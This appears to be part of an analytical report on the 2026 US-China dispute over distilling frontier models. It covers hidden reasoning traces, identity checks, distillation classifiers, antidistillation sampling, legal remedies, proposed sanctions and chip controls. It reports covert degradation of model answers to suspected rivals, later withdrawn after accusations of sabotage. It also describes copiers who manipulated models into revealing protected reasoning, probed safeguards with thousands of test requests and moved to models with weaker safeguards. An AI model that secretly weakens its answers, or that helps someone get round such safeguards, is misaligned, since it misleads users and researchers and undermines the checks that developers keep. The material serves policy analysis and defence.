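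The optimist's case would be stronger if the two governments published a commitment on distillation, or if officials who took part explained that disputes over copying had led to the talks. It would also help if several American developers then reported a lasting fall in suspicious traffic, preferably after an independent auditor had checked their logs. Evidence for mutual vulnerability would have to come from the Chinese side, for example if Moonshot or Alibaba began to keep its best models closed and asked for the same protection from copying that it was offering to Anthropic.

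## Did developers become more secretive?

American developers restricted access to their models without waiting for an agreement. They began hiding reasoning traces before any Chinese company had matched a reasoning model, and by late 2026 they were also limiting who could buy access and what customers could do with it. They cited copying as the reason for only some of these changes.

### From raw traces to summaries

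OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. It wanted to monitor the traces for signs that a model was manipulating its user, and believed this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely. It therefore did not train the traces to follow its content policies, which is why it did not want customers to see them. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on the traces. If he is right, OpenAI hid them partly as a precaution against copying, not in response to a known case.

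The monitoring argument does not fully justify hiding the traces. OpenAI could have published them without training the model to clean them up, at the risk of sometimes showing customers something offensive. The competitive argument is stronger, because anyone could train a model on published traces.

Google was more open at first. The team behind s1 got its training examples from a Gemini API that returned full traces. Google later removed the traces from the API but kept them in AI Studio, its website for developers. In 2025 it replaced the AI Studio traces with summaries for its leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few users of the Gemini app read the traces, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. That explains the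 change to the app better than the change to AI Studio, whose users did read the traces. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that hiding traces makes it much harder for competitors to distil a model. Google may have had that motive, but Kilpatrick did not give it as a reason.

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. If a 250-token summary replaces a 5,000-token reasoning trace, a copier gets 95% less reasoning text to train on.

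Hiding reasoning traces may also help a developer in court. A company can claim a trade secret only if it has made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. LawAI thinks such a claim is weak for ordinary answers, which anyone with an account can get, but would be stronger for full traces that the developer does not publish.

Claude's API also returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, as a "thinking block". The customer's software sends the block back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek had found a way to turn these blocks back into readable traces, so Anthropic restricted how the blocks can be used. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error unless a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it.

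Anthropic introduced the check with Claude Fable 5.1, for API accounts opened from 31 August 2026. It extended the check to every account with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On those two models and two smaller ones, a block works only in the account that created it or in a linked account, so a copier can't move its saved blocks to a new account after a ban.

### Restrictions on who can buy access

Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to customers in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, citing national security. The rule on subsidiaries bars a Chinese developer from opening an account through, for example, an office in Singapore. The developer instead needs a false identity or a reseller, which exposes it to bans and creates shared payment details that help Anthropic connect accounts. The rule may not make copying more expensive, because resellers charge a fraction of the official price.

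In February 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that copiers had most often faked. By September, it could also require proof of identity from any customer whose account showed signs of resale or of use from a country such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans customers who do not provide it.

Anthropic would have had reason to check identities even if nobody had been copying its models. It found that resellers also supplied Claude to a network of deceptive dating apps and to virologists whose research could make viruses more dangerous.

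### Spotting copiers and altering their answers

Anthropic uses classifiers, models that sort requests into categories, to look for attempts to extract reasoning. It combines them with software that looks for coordinated activity across many accounts. When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts.

Blocking a request shows the copier that the developer has noticed. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommended that developers also subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, without telling the account holders. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the alterations could include shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or a change of style. A copier might then pay for poor training data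 without realising it, although the agencies found that Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such defences.

Anthropic had already tried a similar approach in June, and it went badly. When it released Fable 5, it secretly weakened the model's answers to requests for help with building frontier language models, such as work on pretraining software or chip design. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Unlike Fable's safeguards on hacking, biology and distillation, these limits did not notify the user. Anthropic argued that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms, and that the limits would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms" (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*).

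Anthropic dropped the covert limits a day after the release because AI researchers and developers had accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic had aimed the limits at rivals who used Claude for engineering work, not at those who trained on its answers. But the objection applies equally to the agencies' proposal. A customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the developer weakened it, and a researcher who can't tell either might publish a test score that is too low.

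### Outputs that teach a student less

Researchers have also tried to write reasoning traces that are useful to a reader but harmful to a student model. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a method that changes how the teacher chooses each token:

1. The developer picks a small "proxy" model to stand in for the unknown student, and makes a copy of it that is slightly worse at the skill the developer wants to protect.
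2. At each position in the trace, the software compares the probabilities that the proxy and its worsened copy give to every possible next token. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely, training on that token would tend to make a student worse.
3. The teacher chooses such tokens more often, provided that it already considered them plausible.

The new probability of a token x is proportional to

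exp( log p(x)/τ + λ · Δ(x) )

where

Δ(x) = [ log q⁺(x) − log q(x) ] / ε

Here p is the teacher's probability, q is the proxy's, and q⁺ is the worsened copy's. ε is the size of the step that made the copy worse, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose the teacher is choosing between two words, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. If λΔ is 0.5 higher for the second word, its probability rises from 40% to 52%. A reader would hardly notice one such change, but a trace contains thousands of choices.

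Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-weight teacher and a 3-billion-weight student from a different family than the proxy. The method could make the student perform worse than it had before distillation while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. Raising the temperature instead did the same harm only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. Stronger protection still lowers the teacher's accuracy for every customer who receives the altered traces.

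Later work changes the traces in other ways. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that training on rewritten traces reduced students' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, to about 10%, close to random guessing. Replacing only 30 tokens in each trace had little effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes concentrating the changes in a few influential parts of the trace, so the rest stays coherent and the copier is less likely to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) adds that honest users also need readable traces, so the teacher's accuracy alone does not measure the harm to them.

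The protection probably does not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such defences stopped working when the student model was trained further. Savani and colleagues also used models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. If the method worked at Kimi K3's scale, developers could show their traces again, though a trace altered to impair a student model might also mislead a researcher.

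### Do the defences stop copying or move it?

Anthropic has published the most favourable evidence. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports that new methods reduced the data that copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in reasoning tokens extracted.

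Anthropic called this "early evidence". It can count only the extraction it detects, so the count would also fall if copiers hid their activity better. The remaining 1% could still be useful. If Alibaba's summer traffic had fallen by 99%, the company would still have collected about 1.5 million exchanges, several times as many as the SWE-smith team probably needed to train a capable coding model. But if those exchanges no longer contained full reasoning traces, each would be less useful.

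A model's safeguards can deter a copier without stopping it from getting training data from other models. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into hacking exercises and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu gave up on Fable. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to another American developer's top model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, because they judged that both had weaker safeguards. They used the other developer's model to solve the exercises and Opus mainly to grade the solutions.

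OpenAI's hidden reasoning traces have also leaked. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that had been extracting protected reasoning since at least the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

Banning accounts has had a similarly limited effect. Alibaba moved to a second group of accounts when it lost the first. In a case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

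Copiers can also learn from failed attempts. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find which would reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority, but the company used what had worked to launch a larger campaign. Even a defence that stops 99.9% of 12,000 different attempts lets 12 through, and a copier needs only one that it can repeat until the developer notices.

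### Secrecy for other reasons

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models because of their hacking ability. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that the company first gave access to a small number of organisations so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers exploited them. After US export controls interrupted access in June 2026, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that the government had approved.

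Restricting access to Mythos also protects it from copying, because a rival needs access to a model to distil it. A developer worried about copying might therefore find the safety argument convenient. But Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos would apply even if no rival could copy it.

| Measure | Stated reason | Would it probably exist without copying? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hides o1's traces | Monitoring, user experience, competitive advantage | Uncertain |
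| Google replaces Gemini's traces with summaries | A cleaner display | Uncertain |
| Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers | National security | Yes |
| Anthropic checks identities | Resale, use from unsupported countries | Yes, perhaps less strictly |
| Anthropic adds classifiers for distillation | Copying | No |
| Anthropic restricts thinking blocks | Copying, with privacy as a further reason for account limits | No |
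| Anthropic limits access to Mythos | Hacking risk | Yes |

### What researchers and customers lose

Reading a model's reasoning trace is one of the few ways to find out why it did something. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists monitoring of traces among the company's main safety measures for AI agents. Outside researchers can read the traces of open-weight models such as R1, but for the strongest American models they usually have only summaries. A summary might omit a sentence in which the model considers deceiving its user.

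Kambhampati doubts that traces reveal much. In several experiments, models trained on false traces with correct final answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on good traces, so a trace may not explain how a model reached its answer. If Kambhampati is right, researchers lose less than they think when developers hide traces. But even a trace that explains an answer poorly can contain a useful warning, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

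Businesses that build on the models use traces to find errors. Developers on Google's forum complained that without traces, they had to guess why Gemini had failed. VentureBeat pointed out that hiding traces gives customers a reason to choose open models such as R1 and QwQ-32B, which show them in full. A developer that hides traces from copiers may therefore lose customers to these rivals.

Google acknowledged the complaint in the forum thread *Massive Regression*. It promised better summaries and offered developers an encrypted record of Gemini's reasoning, which they cannot read but which lets the model continue a task. It also said that raw traces might one day become a "critical requirement", because people will need to follow what increasingly complex systems do. OpenAI had conceded in 2024 that hiding traces has disadvantages, and said it had trained o1 to include useful ideas from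 its reasoning in its answers.

Classifiers also block some honest customers' requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, but that customers may have to pay for a blocked request. Even a low error rate can matter to someone who runs AI agents. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a task that needed 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block.

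The limits on thinking blocks affect customers whose software rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, usually to shorten it. These customers must either change their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can make Claude write more and raise their costs. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, and that it offers its own tool for shortening conversations. It also says that leaving earlier messages unchanged lets the API reuse stored work, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

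Secretly altered answers would be harder for honest customers to deal with, because they would not know to report a problem. SecureWorld notes that a large business or someone running benchmarks can resemble a copier, and that heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. The agencies' proposed exception for safety researchers would help only those the developer recognises, so companies would have more say over who can study their models reliably.

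## Did governments answer with export controls and sanctions?

A developer that catches someone copying its model can close the copier's accounts, but it may have no other effective remedy. American courts have not decided whether distillation is theft of a trade secret, and copyright law hardly applies to it. In 2026, US officials and members of Congress proposed new penalties. The most prominent penalty the government imposed was on a subsidiary of Alibaba, but the government gave a reason other than copying.

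### Which laws does distillation break?

Copyright protects human expression. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that AI output generally involves too little human contribution to qualify, according to the newsletter *AI's Copyright Boomerang*. Most of Claude's answers therefore have no copyright owner, and a rival can train on them without infringing copyright.

A developer could argue that the copier took the model's skill rather than its words. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares that skill to the software menus in Lotus v. Borland, which a court treated as a "method of operation" that anyone may copy. The money spent on training makes no difference, because the Supreme Court held in Feist v. Rural Telephone that hard work alone does not earn copyright. Hulse, Newby and colleagues point out in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*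 that the student model may also have a different architecture from its teacher, which makes it harder to call the student a copy.

Patents protect methods, but distillation does not by itself use a patented method. To get a patent, a developer must also publish how its invention works, which would reveal the method to rivals.

Trade-secret law offers developers more protection, although it hardly covers a model's ordinary answers, which any customer can get. It also applies only if the rival obtained the secret improperly. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* proposes a broader theory in which the secret is everything the model has learned, and the developer protects it by selling only controlled access. Under that theory, using false accounts might count as improper means. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), a legal paper on using AI to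 take software apart, concludes that trade-secret law prohibits reverse engineering only when it requires some other violation of the law.

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) doubts that the broader theory would succeed. In the closest precedent, Compulife v. Newman, an appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that anyone could request one at a time, but that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Sokhansanj made an exception for full hidden reasoning traces, but wrote in July that there was no evidence that copiers had obtained them. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained such traces.

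A developer would also have to prove that the company it accuses did more than passively receive its information. In a lawsuit, xAI alleged that one of its former engineers had revealed training techniques for Grok 4 while interviewing at OpenAI. A judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received the information, according to an analysis by the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler on the same site as Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. A company that sends millions of requests can't claim to be passive, but one that buys transcripts from a data vendor could still argue that it did not know how the vendor got them.

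The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may fit the copiers' conduct better than any intellectual property law. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in Van Buren v. United States, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate the Act. Sokhansanj thinks evading a ban might be enough. In United States v. Cuomo, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to extract protected records. Alibaba's reported move to new accounts after Anthropic banned the old ones is closer to that case than a single customer's breach of terms would be.

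Contract law gives developers their simplest claim. *Distilling the arguments down* quotes OpenAI's terms, which forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a proxy service opened the account, the developer must connect the service to the copier. The developer must also prove how much harm the breach caused. Tishler told the New York Times that even a clear legal ban would do little about conduct in China, because American courts would struggle to reach it.

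### Did the accusers do the same thing?

American developers built their own models largely by collecting text from the internet, mostly without asking or paying the people who wrote it, and several face lawsuits over this. In *The Fair Use Paradox*, Willems (2025) asks why it should be legal to learn from text written by people but not by a machine. On copyright alone, human authors have the better case, since the law recognises their ownership of what they wrote.

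The usual reply is that the complaint is about how the copiers got access. Johnson reported that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and criticized only covert, industrial-scale copying. *AI's Copyright Boomerang* similarly distinguishes comparing a model with a rival's from sending millions of requests through thousands of fake accounts.

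This answers part of the objection, because a company can consistently believe that it may train on public text and that its customers should not lie about who they are. The reply justifies action against false accounts, but not a claim to own what the model writes. Developers who call the use of their outputs "theft" while defending their own use of other people's writing rely on a distinction that copyright law does not make in their favour.

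Sokhansanj also argues for restraint on practical grounds, because leading developers would gain even more control over AI if they could learn from everyone else while preventing others from learning from their models.

### What the United States proposed and adopted

The table includes measures that only looked like responses to copying.

| Date | US measure | Latest known status | Aimed at distillation? |
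|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Licences for exporting the weights of the largest closed models | Adopted; withdrawn in May 2025 | No |
| April 2026 | White House memorandum on distillation | In force, without penalties | Yes |
| April 2026 | H.R. 8283, a bill on "model theft" | Proposed; a House committee approved it | Yes |
| June 2026 | Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed; Fable returned on 1 July | No |
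| July 2026 | Investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions | Threatened | Yes |
| September 2026 | Bill promoting American open models | Proposed | No |
| October 2026 | AI Cyber Defense Act | Proposed | Yes |
| November 2026 | Seven additions to the Entity List | In force | No |

The Commerce Department announced the rule on model weights a week before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 could not have caused it. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. By Epoch AI's estimates, this threshold would later have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5. The rule restricted the transfer of weights, so it would not have stopped anyone from buying a model's answers through an API.

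The US Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it, saying that it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Less than four months earlier, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying its models. The withdrawal suggests that this accusation did not strongly influence export policy, since it would have given officials a reason to keep at least the rule's controls on model weights.

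Kratsios issued the memorandum on distillation, known as NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. It was addressed to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The White House offered to help developers with their defences and promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign copiers accountable, but committed to no specific measure. The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). A State Department cable soon afterwards named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, and asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

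Also in April, the chairs of two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, including models that might contain copied capabilities. This put pressure on both the copiers and their customers.

The threats became more explicit after the White House accused Moonshot of using Fable to build Kimi K3. Senior officials said Chinese AI companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions, according to Reuters' *China says US threatens AI firms over alleged model copying* (2026).

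Congress also considered gentler measures. One bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It is meant to help American developers compete with Chinese developers for customers, whether or not the Chinese developers had copied anyone's models.

A Republican and a Democrat sponsored the AI Cyber Defense Act in October. It would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation "attack" to exclude ordinary sharing between open projects. The bill would also create a forum at NIST where government and industry could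 work on standards for using AI in cyber defence.

Its Republican sponsor, Pat Harrigan, argued that China is deliberately staying six to twelve months behind, copying American models for 5% to 10% of the cost, and waiting to overtake when the American market falters. If that were China's plan, its leading developers would have little reason to pay for the new architecture and large-scale reinforcement learning behind Kimi K3. Most measurements in 2026 also put the lag at about six months or less.

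### What H.R. 8283 would punish

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised querying of a closed American model to build or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

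- it gets round technical, contractual or geographic limits on access
- it uses false or unauthorised credentials
- it breaks terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs

Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, pattern and timing, including whether they coincided with the development of another model. They would not need direct proof that a company had trained on the answers. The evidence developers have published mostly lacks such proof.

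The definition covers more than Chinese developers with fake accounts. Any foreign person or organisation that carries out such an "attack" counts as an "entity of concern", wherever it is based. A Canadian research group would qualify if it trained a model on a chatbot's answers against the developer's terms, even if it used its real name. The penalties would not apply to an American company that did the same, so they would not cover xAI's admitted distillation of OpenAI's models.

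何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports criticism that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that companies can change whenever they like. Critics want sanctions to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, with explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

The second criticism is that a company might appear on the State Department's proposed public list of "attackers" without the public seeing the main evidence against it, because the department could not publish developers' confidential information without their permission. Critics want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Such summaries could expose errors. The agencies' mistake about DeepSeek in the September advisory on distillation came to light only because they had listed the models.

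Penalties would follow an official assessment. With the bill's deadlines counted from the day it became law, the process would run as follows:

1. By day 180, the government determines which foreign entities have carried out "attacks" and which sell access through fraudulent accounts.
2. By day 210, it reports to Congress and publishes advice on defences.
3. Also by day 210, a committee of government agencies votes on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, which would restrict what American companies may export to them.

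As introduced, the bill limits that vote to conduct after the assessment is complete. If the agencies took the full 180 days, the vote would cover only about 30 days of copying. A company that stopped copying before the assessment was complete would avoid the vote, whatever it had done earlier. The president could still freeze the company's assets for earlier conduct, but would not have to. The limit would give copiers a reason to stop, but let them keep what they had already collected.

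Just Security's contributor, who supports sanctions, accepts that they could hurt American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed companies. Freezing a Chinese developer's assets would raise harder questions for American businesses that build products on its open models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Sanctions on a few developers also can't easily stop others from learning from the open weights and papers those developers publish.

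Sokhansanj thinks sanctions are better for punishment than for prevention. Putting a company on the Entity List would not stop it from buying Claude's answers through a proxy service, and Anthropic already refuses to sell to it. Sokhansanj wants CAISI, the government's testing centre, to study whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities before Congress adopts stronger measures. Just Security's contributor wants quicker action, but also values the bill's assessment because the public record does not show how much any particular Chinese company depends on copying.

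The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April as part of a package of export-control legislation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it and to put the accused developers on the Entity List.

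Congress could also adopt some of these provisions through the annual defence bill, as Just Security noted in the spring. By 15 October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

### Two measures that look like responses

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba was copying Claude on a large scale. Two days later, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government did this because users could bypass the models' safeguards, not because of the alleged copying, and the controls applied to Anthropic rather than Alibaba.

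The order interrupted copying because nobody could buy Fable's answers from Anthropic during the 19 days the model was unavailable. None of the measures aimed at distillation had such a direct effect, but the order also cut off every honest customer.

In the second case, on 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in September, so the listing might seem to be the penalty that Congress was still debating.

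The department instead cited a significant risk that the companies were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). By default, it will now refuse licences to sell them American technology.

Apex signed a contract in January 2024 with Megaspeed, which rents out computing power. That June, Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance. According to customs records, Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit, which companies like Megaspeed commonly require before they buy chips. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing.

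These transactions took place before DeepSeek released R1 and almost two years before the period in which Anthropic counted Alibaba's exchanges. Most of the other listed companies belong to Megaspeed's corporate group, and CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) links Megaspeed to an espionage investigation involving Nvidia. A penalty for distillation would more likely have named Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. Officials may have been more willing to act against Alibaba after the summer's accusations, but the Commerce Department did not cite distillation, and the chip case gave it enough reason to act.

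### What copying implies for chip controls

The US government loosened some chip controls during the dispute. In April 2025, it began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, because of the risk that buyers would use it in a supercomputer, but in July it agreed to grant licences. In December, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming against them. These decisions came after OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek but before the larger disclosures of 2026.

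Anthropic argues that copying strengthens the case for chip controls. It says people see Chinese models catching up and wrongly conclude that the controls have failed, when much of the progress comes from American models. It also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so restricting chips limits copying as well as ordinary training. FDD Action (2026), which supports H.R. 8283, instead calls distillation a "loophole" that lets China get around chip controls.

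How many chips a copier needs depends on what it does with the answers. Training takes roughly six calculations for each active weight and each token:

6 × 104 billion weights × 32 billion tokens ≈ 2 × 10²² calculations

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, and 32 billion tokens is the earlier rough estimate for all the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. The result is about 0.6% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3, or about 17,000 chip-hours at V3's rate, which would cost $34,000 at $2 an hour. Ten times as much text would still take only about 6% of V3's computing power.

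Chip controls would therefore do little to stop a company from collecting copied answers and training on them. They matter much more for pretraining the base model and for the reinforcement learning that follows, and copied text cannot replace either. Anthropic's argument is sound if Anthropic means that a copier still needs many chips to build a near-frontier model, but weak if it means that the copying itself needs them.

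Opponents of the controls can draw the opposite conclusion from the same events. If Chinese companies come within months of the frontier despite having far fewer chips, the controls have produced a smaller lead than their supporters wanted. Copying explains only part of this, since it probably shortened the lag by weeks or a few months. But the lag might have been even shorter without the controls, so it does not prove that they are useless. And if Moonshot did train K3 on restricted GB300 chips, as Kratsios alleged, its success would be better evidence of poor enforcement than of what a company can do without such chips.

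Controls on chips and controls on distillation also address different problems. A company with no restricted chips can still buy a model's answers through a proxy service, and controls on distillation don't prevent chip smuggling. Tighter chip controls may make copying more attractive, because a company that can run fewer experiments gains more from a rival's results. Looser chip controls strengthen the US threat to put a Chinese developer on the Entity List, because a developer that may legally buy the H200 would lose that access if listed.

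### How China replied

On 27 July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry responded to the threats over Kimi K3 by accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism". CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* identifies this as the first direct Chinese government response to the accusation against Moonshot. According to DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*, the ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models and that China would take all necessary measures against any action that materially harmed its interests.

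China's Ministry of Commerce also argued, in its own English text, that Chinese companies release their models at nearly the same time as leading American ones, and that some Chinese models are ahead in certain skills. The case of Kimi K3 showed that neither point rules out distillation.

The ministry responded again on 9 September, a day after American agencies published their advisory on distillation. The agencies had alleged that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry said the accusations had no legal basis. This reply has some merit because American intellectual-property law covers distillation poorly, but it does not rebut the evidence of false accounts.

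The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, since American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. The disclosed examples mostly involve models whose developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, released the weights under permissive licences that allow others to build on them. Anthropic, by contrast, forbids rivals to train on Claude's outputs.

In the same statement, the ministry offered "constructive and professional" talks and threatened unspecified "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. It had made a very similar threat in June, when the United States added Chinese companies to a list of alleged military companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Rebukes US Over ‘Military’ Labeling of Its Top Firms* (2026). Such threats are therefore a poor guide to how strongly China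 would respond to sanctions over copying.

China has imposed some technology restrictions, but for reasons apparently unrelated to distillation. In September 2025, its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. That was months before the main accusations of distillation, and it fits China's longer effort to replace American chips with domestic ones. The United States cited chip diversion when it put Alibaba's subsidiary on the Entity List in November 2026, so the listing did not clearly meet the ministry's condition for countermeasures over distillation.

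## Did copying and open releases speed up the race?

A developer can respond to a rival within days by bringing a release forward or cutting a price, whereas sanctions take months to prepare. On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the model impressive in a post and wrote, "we will pull up some releases." Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduces the post.

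Altman was reacting to a competitor's progress. He did not mention distillation, and OpenAI's next reasoning models did not arrive earlier than planned.

### What OpenAI had already scheduled

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January 2025. It had planned the launch before R1 came out, although the timing made it look like a quick response. Quartz reported in December 2024 that OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January, and according to Willison, outside safety researchers had until 10 January to apply to test it. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised o3-mini and would ship it in about two weeks (Windows Central, 2025). The full o3 model was due shortly after o3-mini, but OpenAI did not release it until April.

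Kimi K3 was a bigger surprise. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months, according to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026). Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max three days after K3's launch, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within two weeks. Both companies must have begun training these models well before K3 appeared, so K3 could have affected only the launch dates. Alphabet's shares fell on the day K3 launched, after reports that Google was delaying a flagship model, according to the broadcaster KRDO.

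### Shorter gaps between models

Developers did release models more often after 2024.

| Developer | Models, in order | Period | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | March 2024–April 2026 | 14, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| OpenAI | o1, o3, GPT-5 | September 2024–August 2025 | 7, 4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | April–July 2026 | 3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.6, K3, K3.1 Pro | July 2025–October 2026 | 6, 3, 3, 3 |

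The Opus figures exaggerate the change, because Anthropic released strong mid-sized models during the 14-month gap. Even so, a new flagship about every three months had become normal by 2026. *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (alckasoc, 2026), a personal research review, counts eight flagship releases between 12 and 30 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before DeepSeek released V4.

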